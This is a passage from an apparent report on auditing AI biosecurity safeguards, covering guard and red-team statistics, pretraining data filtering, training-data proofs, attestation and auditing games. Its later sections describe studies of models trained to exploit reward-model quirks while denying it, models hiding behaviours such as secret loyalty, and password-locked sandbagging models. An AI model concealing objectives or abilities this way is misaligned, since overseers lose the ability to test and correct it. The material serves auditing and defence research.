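The removal figures are the least informative of these results. They show how many articles were removed, but the paper does not report how many hazardous articles each list missed or how many harmless ones it removed. It is hard to believe that 70% of a coronavirus library is hazardous. Meng and Zhang also did not train a model on the remaining articles. Llama had finished its pretraining before they began, so their filter can't have contributed to the 3.0%. Testing whether filtering makes a model less knowledgeable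 requires a different kind of experiment.

### How much 60 prompts can show

Meng and Zhang recommend the middle tier, which caught 18 of 30 harmful prompts, a recall of 60%. Another 30 prompts of the same kind might have given a noticeably different figure. They name the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval as their measure of this uncertainty. Its lower limit is the true recall at which a guard would catch 18 or more of 30 prompts only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the true recall at which a guard would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

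The exact interval for recall is about 41% to 77%, so the guard might miss anywhere from under a quarter to over half of such prompts. The same method gives a false-positive rate, measured at 2 out of 30, of about 1% to 22%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the exact interval too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 42% to 75% for recall. The range is wide because there are so few prompts, and the choice of method hardly changes it.

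The strict tier caught four more harmful prompts than the middle tier and blocked eleven more safe ones. Meng and Zhang prefer the middle tier because it has the highest F1, but F1 weights missed harmful prompts and wrongly blocked safe ones equally. A company worried about a pandemic might reasonably give more weight to the missed prompts, or to the wrongly blocked ones if most of its users are biologists.

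Precision also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which was half in the test. Suppose the share in real use were one in 1,000 (an invented figure). Out of 100,000 requests, the middle tier would then catch 60 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 6,660 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to below 1%, although the guard had not changed, and staff who review blocked requests would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

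The test also measures the word lists more than the full guard, because Meng and Zhang ran the input guard by default with only the keyword and spelling checks on. The more specific biological check was in the guard that runs after the model.

### An interval that does not fit

The paper gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.0% for the 3.0% attack success rate. The chart's caption labels this a Clopper–Pearson interval, but it can't be one.

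An exact interval around a low percentage extends further above the percentage than below it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. The exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Meng and Zhang's paper gives a rate of 3.0% with an interval from 1.0% to 5.0%, exactly two points either way. An exact interval around 3.0% with a lower limit of 1.0% would have an upper limit of nearly 7%, and one with an upper limit of 5.0% would have a lower limit above 1.6%, so no number of prompts gives both published limits.

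The usual normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does fit. It gives a symmetric interval of about 1.0 to 5.0% for a test of roughly 270 or 280 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using this formula for small tests because it usually understates the uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

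The paper does not say how many prompts were behind the 3.0%. The interval for the earlier rate of 59.7%, which runs from 55.6 to 63.7%, would fit about 570. The missing number decides whether the framework demonstrably met its target:

| Possible result after alignment | Attack success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 successes in 570 prompts | 3.0% | 1.7% to 4.7% |
| 8 successes in 267 prompts | 3.0% | 1.3% to 5.8% |

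The whole interval is under 5% with the larger test, but with the smaller one the true rate could well be above 5%. The discrepancy may have an innocent cause, such as a plotting script that used a different formula than the text, or an interval computed across repeated runs. Anyone with the two counts could quickly resolve it.

Larger organisations leave such counts out too. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. That rate, for Claude 2, is still ambiguous because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so a reader can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

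### Did alignment training cause the fall?

Meng and Zhang credit alignment training with the largest single gain. The smaller test supports them, because attack success fell from 30% to 10% while the share of prompts blocked by the input guard stayed at 30%. If half of the 60 prompts were harmful, as in the guard test, successes fell from nine to three, and the exact interval around the new rate is about 2% to 27%. This is convincing evidence that attack success fell, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

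The red-team results are harder to interpret because the share of prompts blocked by the input guard rose from 15% to 40%. The guard acts before a prompt reaches the model, so training the model can't change how the guard handles a given prompt. Either the guard's rules or the attacker's prompts must have changed, and Mode 4 is designed to change both. The same figure repeats the fall from 59.7% to 3.0%, some of which may therefore be due to the guard.

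Other figures are further evidence that the tests before and after alignment were not the same. Mean recall rose from 0.674 to 0.910, the mean false-positive rate fell from 0.268 to 0.027, and mean precision rose from 0.752 to 0.868. Precision depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the share of harmful prompts, so we can calculate that share from the other three figures. It is about 55% before alignment and 16% after. If the share had stayed at 55%, precision after alignment should have been about 0.98. Averaging over runs could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

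The outcome shares also seem inconsistent with the attack success rate. Before alignment, the two guards blocked 15% and 25% of prompts, and safe completions made up another 55 to 60%. This leaves at most 5% for all other outcomes, including successful attacks, but the reported attack success rate was 59.7%. These percentages presumably have different denominators, which the paper does not state.

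*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers, what the attacker may do and how the tester combines repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each test measures its quantity accurately. A fall from 59.7% to 3.0% on one fixed set of prompts, with one guard and one judge, would be strong evidence about alignment training. If the prompts and the guard also changed, the fall is evidence about the training and the guard together, measured on two different tests.

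Repeated attempts alone can raise a success rate from 3% to about 26%, if the tester counts a set of ten independent tries as a success when any one of them works. Either number could be reported as the "attack success rate".

The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful, and the paper does not describe one for these results. When harmful answers are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. A judge that wrongly labels 3% of harmless answers as harmful would report a 3% rate for a system that never failed. A judge that misses technical detail could overlook harmful answers and report too low a rate.

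### "No successful jailbreaks" and the rule of three

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In their abstract, Meng and Zhang report no successful jailbreaks during continuous automated red-teaming "under the tested protocol". But the results section does not give a count of zero for Mode 4, and the red-team figure shows an attack success rate of 3.0% after alignment.

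Both statements could be true if they refer to different runs. With a true rate of 3%, a run of 50 independent attempts would produce no successes about 22% of the time, and a run of 100 would produce none about 5% of the time. A short run with no successes is therefore compatible with a system that fails 3% of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret the result.

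An auditor who sees no failures in 300 independent tests can infer with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after n clean tests at about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures in n independent trials with failure rate p, equal to 5% and solving for p. The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

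A system with no failures in 60 trials could thus still have a failure rate of up to about 5%, and one with no failures in 100 trials could have a rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks and concludes that tests of ordinary size work well for harms that occur about 1% of the time, but are far too small for very rare ones. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would complete a 520-prompt test without a failure about 95% of the time.

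That is awkward for biosecurity, where even a very rare failure could matter. Nobody has good figures for how rare the relevant failures are.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the test prompts come from the same population as future ones. An attacker who learns from each reply violates both assumptions.

Kaur argues that a whole adaptive campaign should count as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies before it. Suppose a red team runs ten campaigns of 100 prompts and never succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.3% if each prompt counts as a trial, but the exact limit is about 26% if each campaign does. A report that gives only the number of prompts would make the safeguard look almost a hundred times better than the evidence allows.

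The attacker in Mode 4 mutates its earlier prompts, so many of its prompts are probably similar. Even on a fixed list, similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. With groups of ten similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1.9 to get the effective number.

The other assumption fails for a more basic reason, which is that attackers look for prompts the test's designers didn't think of. A determined attacker could send only prompts that exploit a weakness the test would hit once in a million prompts. After finding that weakness, the attacker can use it again or tell others about it, so the next attempt no longer has a small, independent chance of success.

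Adaptive red-teaming can still give an auditor more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts, if the campaign nearly always breaks a weak system and seldom breaks a strong one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000.

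To use this, the auditor has to know how often the attacker succeeds against a model known to be weak. Meng and Zhang provide part of this information. They report that 59.7% of attacks got through before alignment, so the attacker was evidently not incompetent. The auditor still needs the success rate for whole campaigns, preferably from fresh starts against both versions of the model.

### The limits that Meng and Zhang concede

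Meng and Zhang acknowledge several of these problems. They say that some experiments use a small set of prompts, which leaves statistical uncertainty even with exact intervals, and that independent replication on public test suites would better support their results. They list attacks spread over a whole conversation and prompts in several languages as future work.

Meng and Zhang also limit their claims to text assistance in biology. Their study covers neither models that generate DNA or protein sequences nor systems that control laboratories. This limit matters because, as *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) shows, safeguards that work on ordinary language can't determine whether an amino acid sequence in an answer encodes a threat. Meng and Zhang's guard includes sequence checks, but their study doesn't establish how well the checks work on such answers.

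### What an auditor would still need

The paper states no release of code or data. The main conclusions would be checkable with a fairly short list of records:

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| All prompt sets, with sources, families and labels | How many prompts were behind the 3.0%, and were they the same before and after? |
| Dated versions of the keyword lists, thresholds and guard settings | Did the guard change between the tests? |
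| Base weights, LoRA correction and training examples | Which model did they test, and had it trained on the test attacks? |
| Result for every prompt, with the full answer and the judge's verdict | Do the published rates follow from the answers, and was the judge right? |
| Guard decision logs, including permissions and all five checks | Which layer stopped each attack? |
| Red-team histories, with the start and end of each campaign | How many independent campaigns failed, and which successes went back into training? |

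With the records, an auditor could also run a better experiment by testing the same unseen prompts on the original model and the aligned one, each with the guards on and off. Comparing the four results would show how much each layer contributes, including how often one catches what another misses.

Some of this material is too hazardous to publish, such as attack prompts that worked. A full keyword list may also help people word requests to avoid it. But hazardous material can still be shared under restrictions. *BioSafe-Guard* is a classifier that flags requests to design toxins. Its developers review each application for the weights by hand and grant access only to individual verified researchers, who must agree not to redistribute them. The developers can withdraw access at any time. Meng and Zhang could offer their prompts and logs on similar terms, and could publish the missing counts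 without restriction.

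## Training data: filter records and tests of what the model still knows

A developer that says it filtered hazardous biology out of its training data is claiming that a given filter, with given settings, ran over the whole corpus before training, and that the resulting model lacks that knowledge. Meng and Zhang's counts of removed articles address only the first claim.

A filter can run exactly as described and still let through enough text for the model to learn the subject. A model may also know little virology only because it is small and had little training, in which case a bigger model might learn a good deal from the same corpus.

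### The records a filter should leave

To check the filtering process, an auditor has to reconstruct what went in, what the filter did and what came out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, gives unusually full figures for a two-stage filter. A keyword list flags documents, and a classifier then selects which of those to remove. The strongest version has no classifier and removes every flagged document.

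| Record | What an auditor can check with it | Reported by O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the corpus before and after filtering | Nobody swapped or edited the files later | A public web corpus of 409,935,485 documents before filtering (a count, not a fingerprint) |
| Filter version and threshold | A rerun removes the same documents | 6,178 keywords; classifier threshold of 0.0105 |
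| Counts removed at each stage | Each stage ran on the whole corpus | Keywords alone: 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining, 9.36% in the final phase |
| Labelled samples of removed and kept documents | How often the filter errs in each direction | Keywords caught 98% of target documents in a test set; 44% to 58% of what they flagged was on target |
| Data added later | Nothing went around the filter | A final phase drawn from 89 million documents, filtered separately |

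How much a filter removes depends heavily on its threshold, the classifier score above which a document is removed. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. A developer could truthfully describe either as "filtering with a classifier". Even a careful written description can be ambiguous. The paper gives the keyword rule once as two or more terms and once as more than two, and readers can check which is right only because O'Brien and colleagues released their code.

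The labelled samples need the closest reading. The 98% figure comes from a test set that combines papers sorted by experts, machine rewrites of such papers, and web pages labelled by a language model. Because this isn't a random, human-labelled sample of the corpus, the filter may miss more than 2% of the hazardous text on the open web.

An auditor could rerun a filter like this one with relatively little computation, because the whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. The obstacle is that developers disclose too little about their filters. By August 2025 several frontier developers had said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it measured success.

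### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 documents at random from a filtered corpus of 100 million, and biologists find nothing hazardous in them. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the corpus, or 300,000 documents, is hazardous. Lowering that limit to 1,000 documents would require finding nothing hazardous in a sample of about 300,000, which is more than a team of experts could reasonably read. If the biologists recognise only 80% of hazardous documents, the limit from the original 1,000-document sample rises to about 375,000.

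She can do better by sampling where the filter probably failed, such as among documents that scored just below the threshold. If there are two million of these and a sample of 1,000 contains no hazardous ones, at most about 6,000 of the two million are hazardous. But this sample doesn't cover the other 98 million documents, which is where hazardous text in another language or with unlisted vocabulary would be, so she needs the general sample as well.

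Nobody has a good figure for how many documents are too many. Chan and colleagues cite a study of medical language models in which replacing as little as 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) with misinformation led to more harmful answers but did not consistently change scores on standard benchmarks. This suggests that shares far below 0.3% can matter, although planting false information in a model is different from teaching it a technique.

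Whole documents may also be the wrong unit to filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short French passages in English web pages. A document-level filter must either let such passages through or discard a lot of harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. An auditor of that kind of filter would need a record of which tokens the developer hid within each document, since a log of removed documents would be nearly useless.

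### Training the same model with and without the filter

The most direct way to test the second half of the claim is to train two models that differ only in the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology that its writers considered harmless in itself.

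Many of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, higher than both of the main filtered models on the full set (40% and 41%). Three other language models, shown only the answer choices, all picked the right one for 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also built a second version in which the model is given each answer separately, and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to them.

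| Test | Chance | No filter | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice without the easy guesses (868 questions) | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Each answer scored separately (1,076 questions) | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | – | 56.1% | 55.5% |

With this many questions, the sampling error is about three points either way, so the filtered model's score is indistinguishable from guessing on the second test and clearly better than guessing on the first. It may have done better on the first because it still uses tricks for multiple-choice questions, or because it has some of the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a filtered model was less used to the format than the unfiltered one. When they gave both models extra practice on multiple-choice questions, each gained about two points.

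Filtering training data removes information from a model's memory, but the model can still use that information when it reads it elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. This is a serious limit for agents, which can search the literature. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little help. That is probably right for simple facts, but less so for papers that a novice couldn't follow unaided.

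Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions by 33%, which is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that was lost. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the relative drop could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. In *Deep Ignorance*, the drop calculated this way for the same pair of models is 42% on the first test and complete on the second. A relative drop is hard to interpret unless the developer also names the test and gives the raw scores.

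A developer that reports only its classifier's test score hasn't shown that its filter works on the corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones, and compared six methods on them. A large model following written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with a much smaller trained model that scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check, the resulting filter slightly increased the pretrained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, which suggests that the filter removed few harmless documents but doesn't show how many harmful ones it missed.

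### Scale

Frontier developers are unlikely to train a second full-size model just to test a filter. The realistic substitute is to compare two small models, but the filter's effect on them may not carry over to large ones.

The evidence for filtering is encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

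In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and some without viral proteins, and tested how well each ranked the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost the same amount.

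Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. At one model size in their study, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large, so the number of entries removed is a poor guide to a filter's effect. In their largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss in predicting sequences. A developer that reports only an average could therefore be hiding, perhaps unknowingly, subjects on which its filter did almost nothing.

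### Knowledge that comes back

Biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, depend heavily on filtering because they can't refuse a request. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well these models predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes).

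The researchers applied them to Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans. In a summary for Princeton University, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that modest further training restored some of the missing ability, and that the model's internal layers contained some useful information even without that training. They add that the ability is too weak and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily. The correlation with measured mutation effects was only about 0.2, and the virulence data covered a single virus.

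Evo 2 had no unfiltered version for comparison, so the benchmark for its internal layers was a different model that had never been filtered. This makes it hard to tell whether the filter missed something or the model inferred it from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones, and they too found that further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. Restoring bigger models took more resources, but the amount stayed modest at every size they tried. They kept the weights and the retraining code private because the result could help someone undo a filter. They also point out that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that nobody has yet established how such scores translate into a risk of harm.

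An audit of a filter should therefore examine the model's internal states as well as its answers. Chan and colleagues think that methods for reading these states can help distinguish suppressed knowledge from knowledge that is gone, though these methods can't certify that a capability is absent.

### Proving which data a model saw

Fingerprints identify the exact contents of a corpus, but they don't show that a model was trained on it. A developer could fingerprint a clean corpus and train on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights.

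In one of the checks they propose, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't later pick a seed that fits a false account of the training. Another uses the fact that a model does temporarily better on examples it has just seen. If a saved version of the model shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it was trained on just before the save, the account is probably false. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

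A more literal method is to repeat the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, would have the developer hand over a series of saved versions of the model and a list of the data used between them. The verifier reruns stretches of the training to see whether they produce the next version. Checking every stretch would mean training the model again, so in practice she would check a few. She also has to examine the starting weights, since the developer might already have trained them on other data. Companies may refuse to reveal such records for commercial reasons.

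*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't work if some of the data is unknown before training begins, as in reinforcement learning, where the data comes from the model's own attempts. Developers train agents partly with reinforcement learning.

To check a biology filter, the auditor needs proof that the model did *not* see certain data, but statistical tests usually show only that a model did see something. *Training Witnesses* (2026) claims to provide negative evidence with formal guarantees. If the claim holds up, it would be a real advance, but the proof would still cover only data that somebody has specified, so ruling out a particular paper wouldn't rule out a blog post that summarises it.

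Because these proofs require so much computation, cryptographers have mostly responded by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to link a model to its claimed dataset without proving each step of training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider the computation needed to prove a full training run prohibitive for large language models. Their system instead proves how a finished model performs on test sequences that the auditor chooses, while keeping the weights secret. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, counting only the operations that the benchmarks covered. This is fast enough to be useful, but the proofs verify only a test result and don't establish the history of the training data.

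### When the log and the test disagree

A filter log can prove that the developer filtered the training data, and a capability test can put a bound on what the model still knows. An auditor who has only one of them has to take the developer's word for the other, which matters most when the two conflict.

A model may still score well above chance on virology even if the log is complete and a rerun removes the same documents. The classifier may have missed relevant passages, staff may have added data after the filter ran, or the model may have worked out the answers from ordinary biology, so the score doesn't prove that the developer lied. An auditor with the necessary records can investigate by searching the kept documents for text close to the questions the model got right, and by testing saved versions of the model from before and after each addition of data.

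If the model scores at chance and the filter records are missing, the low score might come from refusals, a badly chosen question format or a weak tester. Such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, so a more skilled tester might get more out of the same model. Even if the model does lack the knowledge, nobody can tell whether the filter is the reason. The developer would then have little basis for promising that its next model, larger and trained on more data, will lack it too.

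## Alignment training: lineage records and experiments with auditors

An auditor can search the list of documents that a data filter removed, but alignment training leaves only changed weights. The tendency to refuse a request depends on a great many weights together, so an auditor can't yet measure it by inspecting them. She has to infer it by sending requests and counting refusals.

That count describes one version of the model and one set of requests. The developer may train the model further after the test, or serve customers a different version. The model may also refuse more often when it detects a test. These problems make alignment training the hardest layer to document, and its test results mean little without a history of the model.

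### What the lineage record should contain

A lineage record documents the chain from training data through each version of the weights to the model that customers use. For alignment training, it needs at least these entries:

- The base weights, meaning the model just before alignment training. The auditor needs them to compare behaviour before and after.
- The preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked) and its source. If people chose the better answers, she needs their instructions. If another model chose them, she needs to know which version.
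- The written behaviour policy in force at the time. A model that gives general answers about a pathogen isn't faulty if the policy allowed them.
- The training settings, including the method, the length of training and any separate correction file.
- Every checkpoint with its test results, including the bad ones.
- Every change after the last safety test, such as further training, compression of the weights or a new system prompt.

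Lineage records should include changes that have nothing to do with safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally erode a model's safeguards. A developer that tunes a model for customer service in May therefore can't rely on a biology test from April.

An experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows the value of old checkpoints. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit quirks in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For example, Llama recommended films when nobody had asked. It was first trained on documents describing the quirks, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to exploit them, and finally trained with more DPO to hide that it was doing so. After each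 stage, an automated questioner held 100 conversations with it. The model revealed its behavior after the first two stages but almost never after the third, even when the questioner already knew about it, although it still exploited the quirks as much as before.

An auditor with access only to the final model would have received consistent denials, but one with an earlier checkpoint could have learned the objective by asking. The preference data for the last stage would also have exposed the problem, because in each pair the preferred answer concealed the objective. A comparable fault in biology would be a model trained to deny having virology knowledge that it retains. A dishonest developer could omit the revealing checkpoint, so the auditor also needs a way to check that the record is complete, such as compute accounting.

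### Matching the tested model to the served model

A model's fingerprint (a hash of its weights file) changes if even one weight changes, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. If the auditor records the fingerprint during the test and later computes the same fingerprint from a file on the developer's servers, that file is identical to the one tested.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the servers use that file to answer customers' requests. It also doesn't cover anything outside the file, such as the system prompt, the guard or a separate correction to the weights. Even a harmless conversion, such as rounding the weights to save memory, changes the fingerprint, so the lineage record has to link the converted file to the original.

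Attestation can show what a server loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual method, which relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a computer whose contents even the operating system can't read. The processor measures the code and data loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the measurements with the expected ones.

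Two recent designs apply this to language models. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the loading software starts the model only if the weights, settings and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) match fixed fingerprints. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an environment that signs a fingerprint of the base model and its correction file together, and ties it to the system prompt, inputs and output, so a user can trace an answer to a particular model.

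Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the audit itself in *Attestable Audits*. The developer loads encrypted weights into a sealed environment and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material. This would suit tests that contain hazardous biology questions. The environment publishes the result with a signature that covers the fingerprints of the model and the tests. When a user later sends a prompt, another sealed environment checks that the weights match the audited ones before running them, then returns the answer with a signed link to the audit result.

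Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as serving the model on a graphics chip without the sealed environment, and produced under two tokens a second instead of about 200. They expect that suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model, prove that it was derived from the full one, and then serve the full one on the basis of that audit. This is a weakness for a biology safeguard, because deriving one model from the other doesn't guarantee that both refuse the same requests.

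Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Each signed report also covers only the environment that produced it. A developer could answer the auditor from attested servers and everyone else from ordinary ones, unless customers check the signatures too. Anthropic passes most biology requests from Fable to an older model, so an auditor would have to match both models and check the software that chooses between them. Even with all of this in place, attestation would show only that customers get the audited model, not that the audit was sound.

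### Games with a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated the original version of the model that hides its interest in the reward model's quirks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the weights and training data enabled a team to uncover the hidden objective, while the team limited to the programming interface did not. This suggests that access matters, but one failure isn't enough to separate the effect of access from the team's skill. A human team also can't play the game again, because it would already know the answer.

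*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic project that avoided this problem by using AI agents as auditors. A single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Two tools were essential, one for reading the model's internal states and one for searching its training data. The agents' reliance on the search tool is direct evidence that lineage records help an auditor. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so its success rates may be inflated.

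*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Even by this lenient standard, an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it a helper model to write many varied prompts raised the rate to as much as 58.0%. Tools for reading internal states helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools did.

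The result depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents that described it, but largely lost its advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. An auditor who knows how a model was trained can therefore better judge how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

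The two projects reached different conclusions about the value of reading a model's internals, perhaps because they used different models and tools. *AuditBench* did not include a search of the training data, so it can't show how much that part of a lineage record adds to an audit.

### When a model hides an ability

Developers decide how strong a model's biology safeguards must be partly by testing what it can do. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test, could therefore leave it with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password or trigger. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting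 habits, such as overusing double negatives.

A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining internal states. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

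The most useful result was that training on one correct worked example from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. The team ran out of time to try this on every model and task. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator with at least AL2 access could train a model this way as a precaution before measuring its abilities in biology, without having to decide whether it was sandbagging.

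Under the rules, the second team also lacked the information a lineage record would provide. It was not told how the red team had trained the models, and it could not try to work out which original models they came from, because it could then have compared the originals' scores with those of the red team's versions. One sandbagger came from a model with 70 billion weights and imitated one with 8 billion. An auditor with the original model's weights could have run both it and the sandbagger and seen the drop in scores.

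Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also deliberately trained models to sandbag, and sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier or harder to find.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to find out what an auditor gains from each resource. They varied the number of queries, access to the model's internal layers, and computing power, which they measured as the size of the auditor's probe. A probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to detect a property of the audited model. They tried many combinations on three tasks, repeating each combination 64 times.

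In the fairness task, the probe estimated how much a model's average predictions differed between two groups. In the manipulation task, it predicted whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. In the third task, it predicted whether a language model's reply was a lie. The last two tasks are scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

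| Task | Models audited | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | First visible internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

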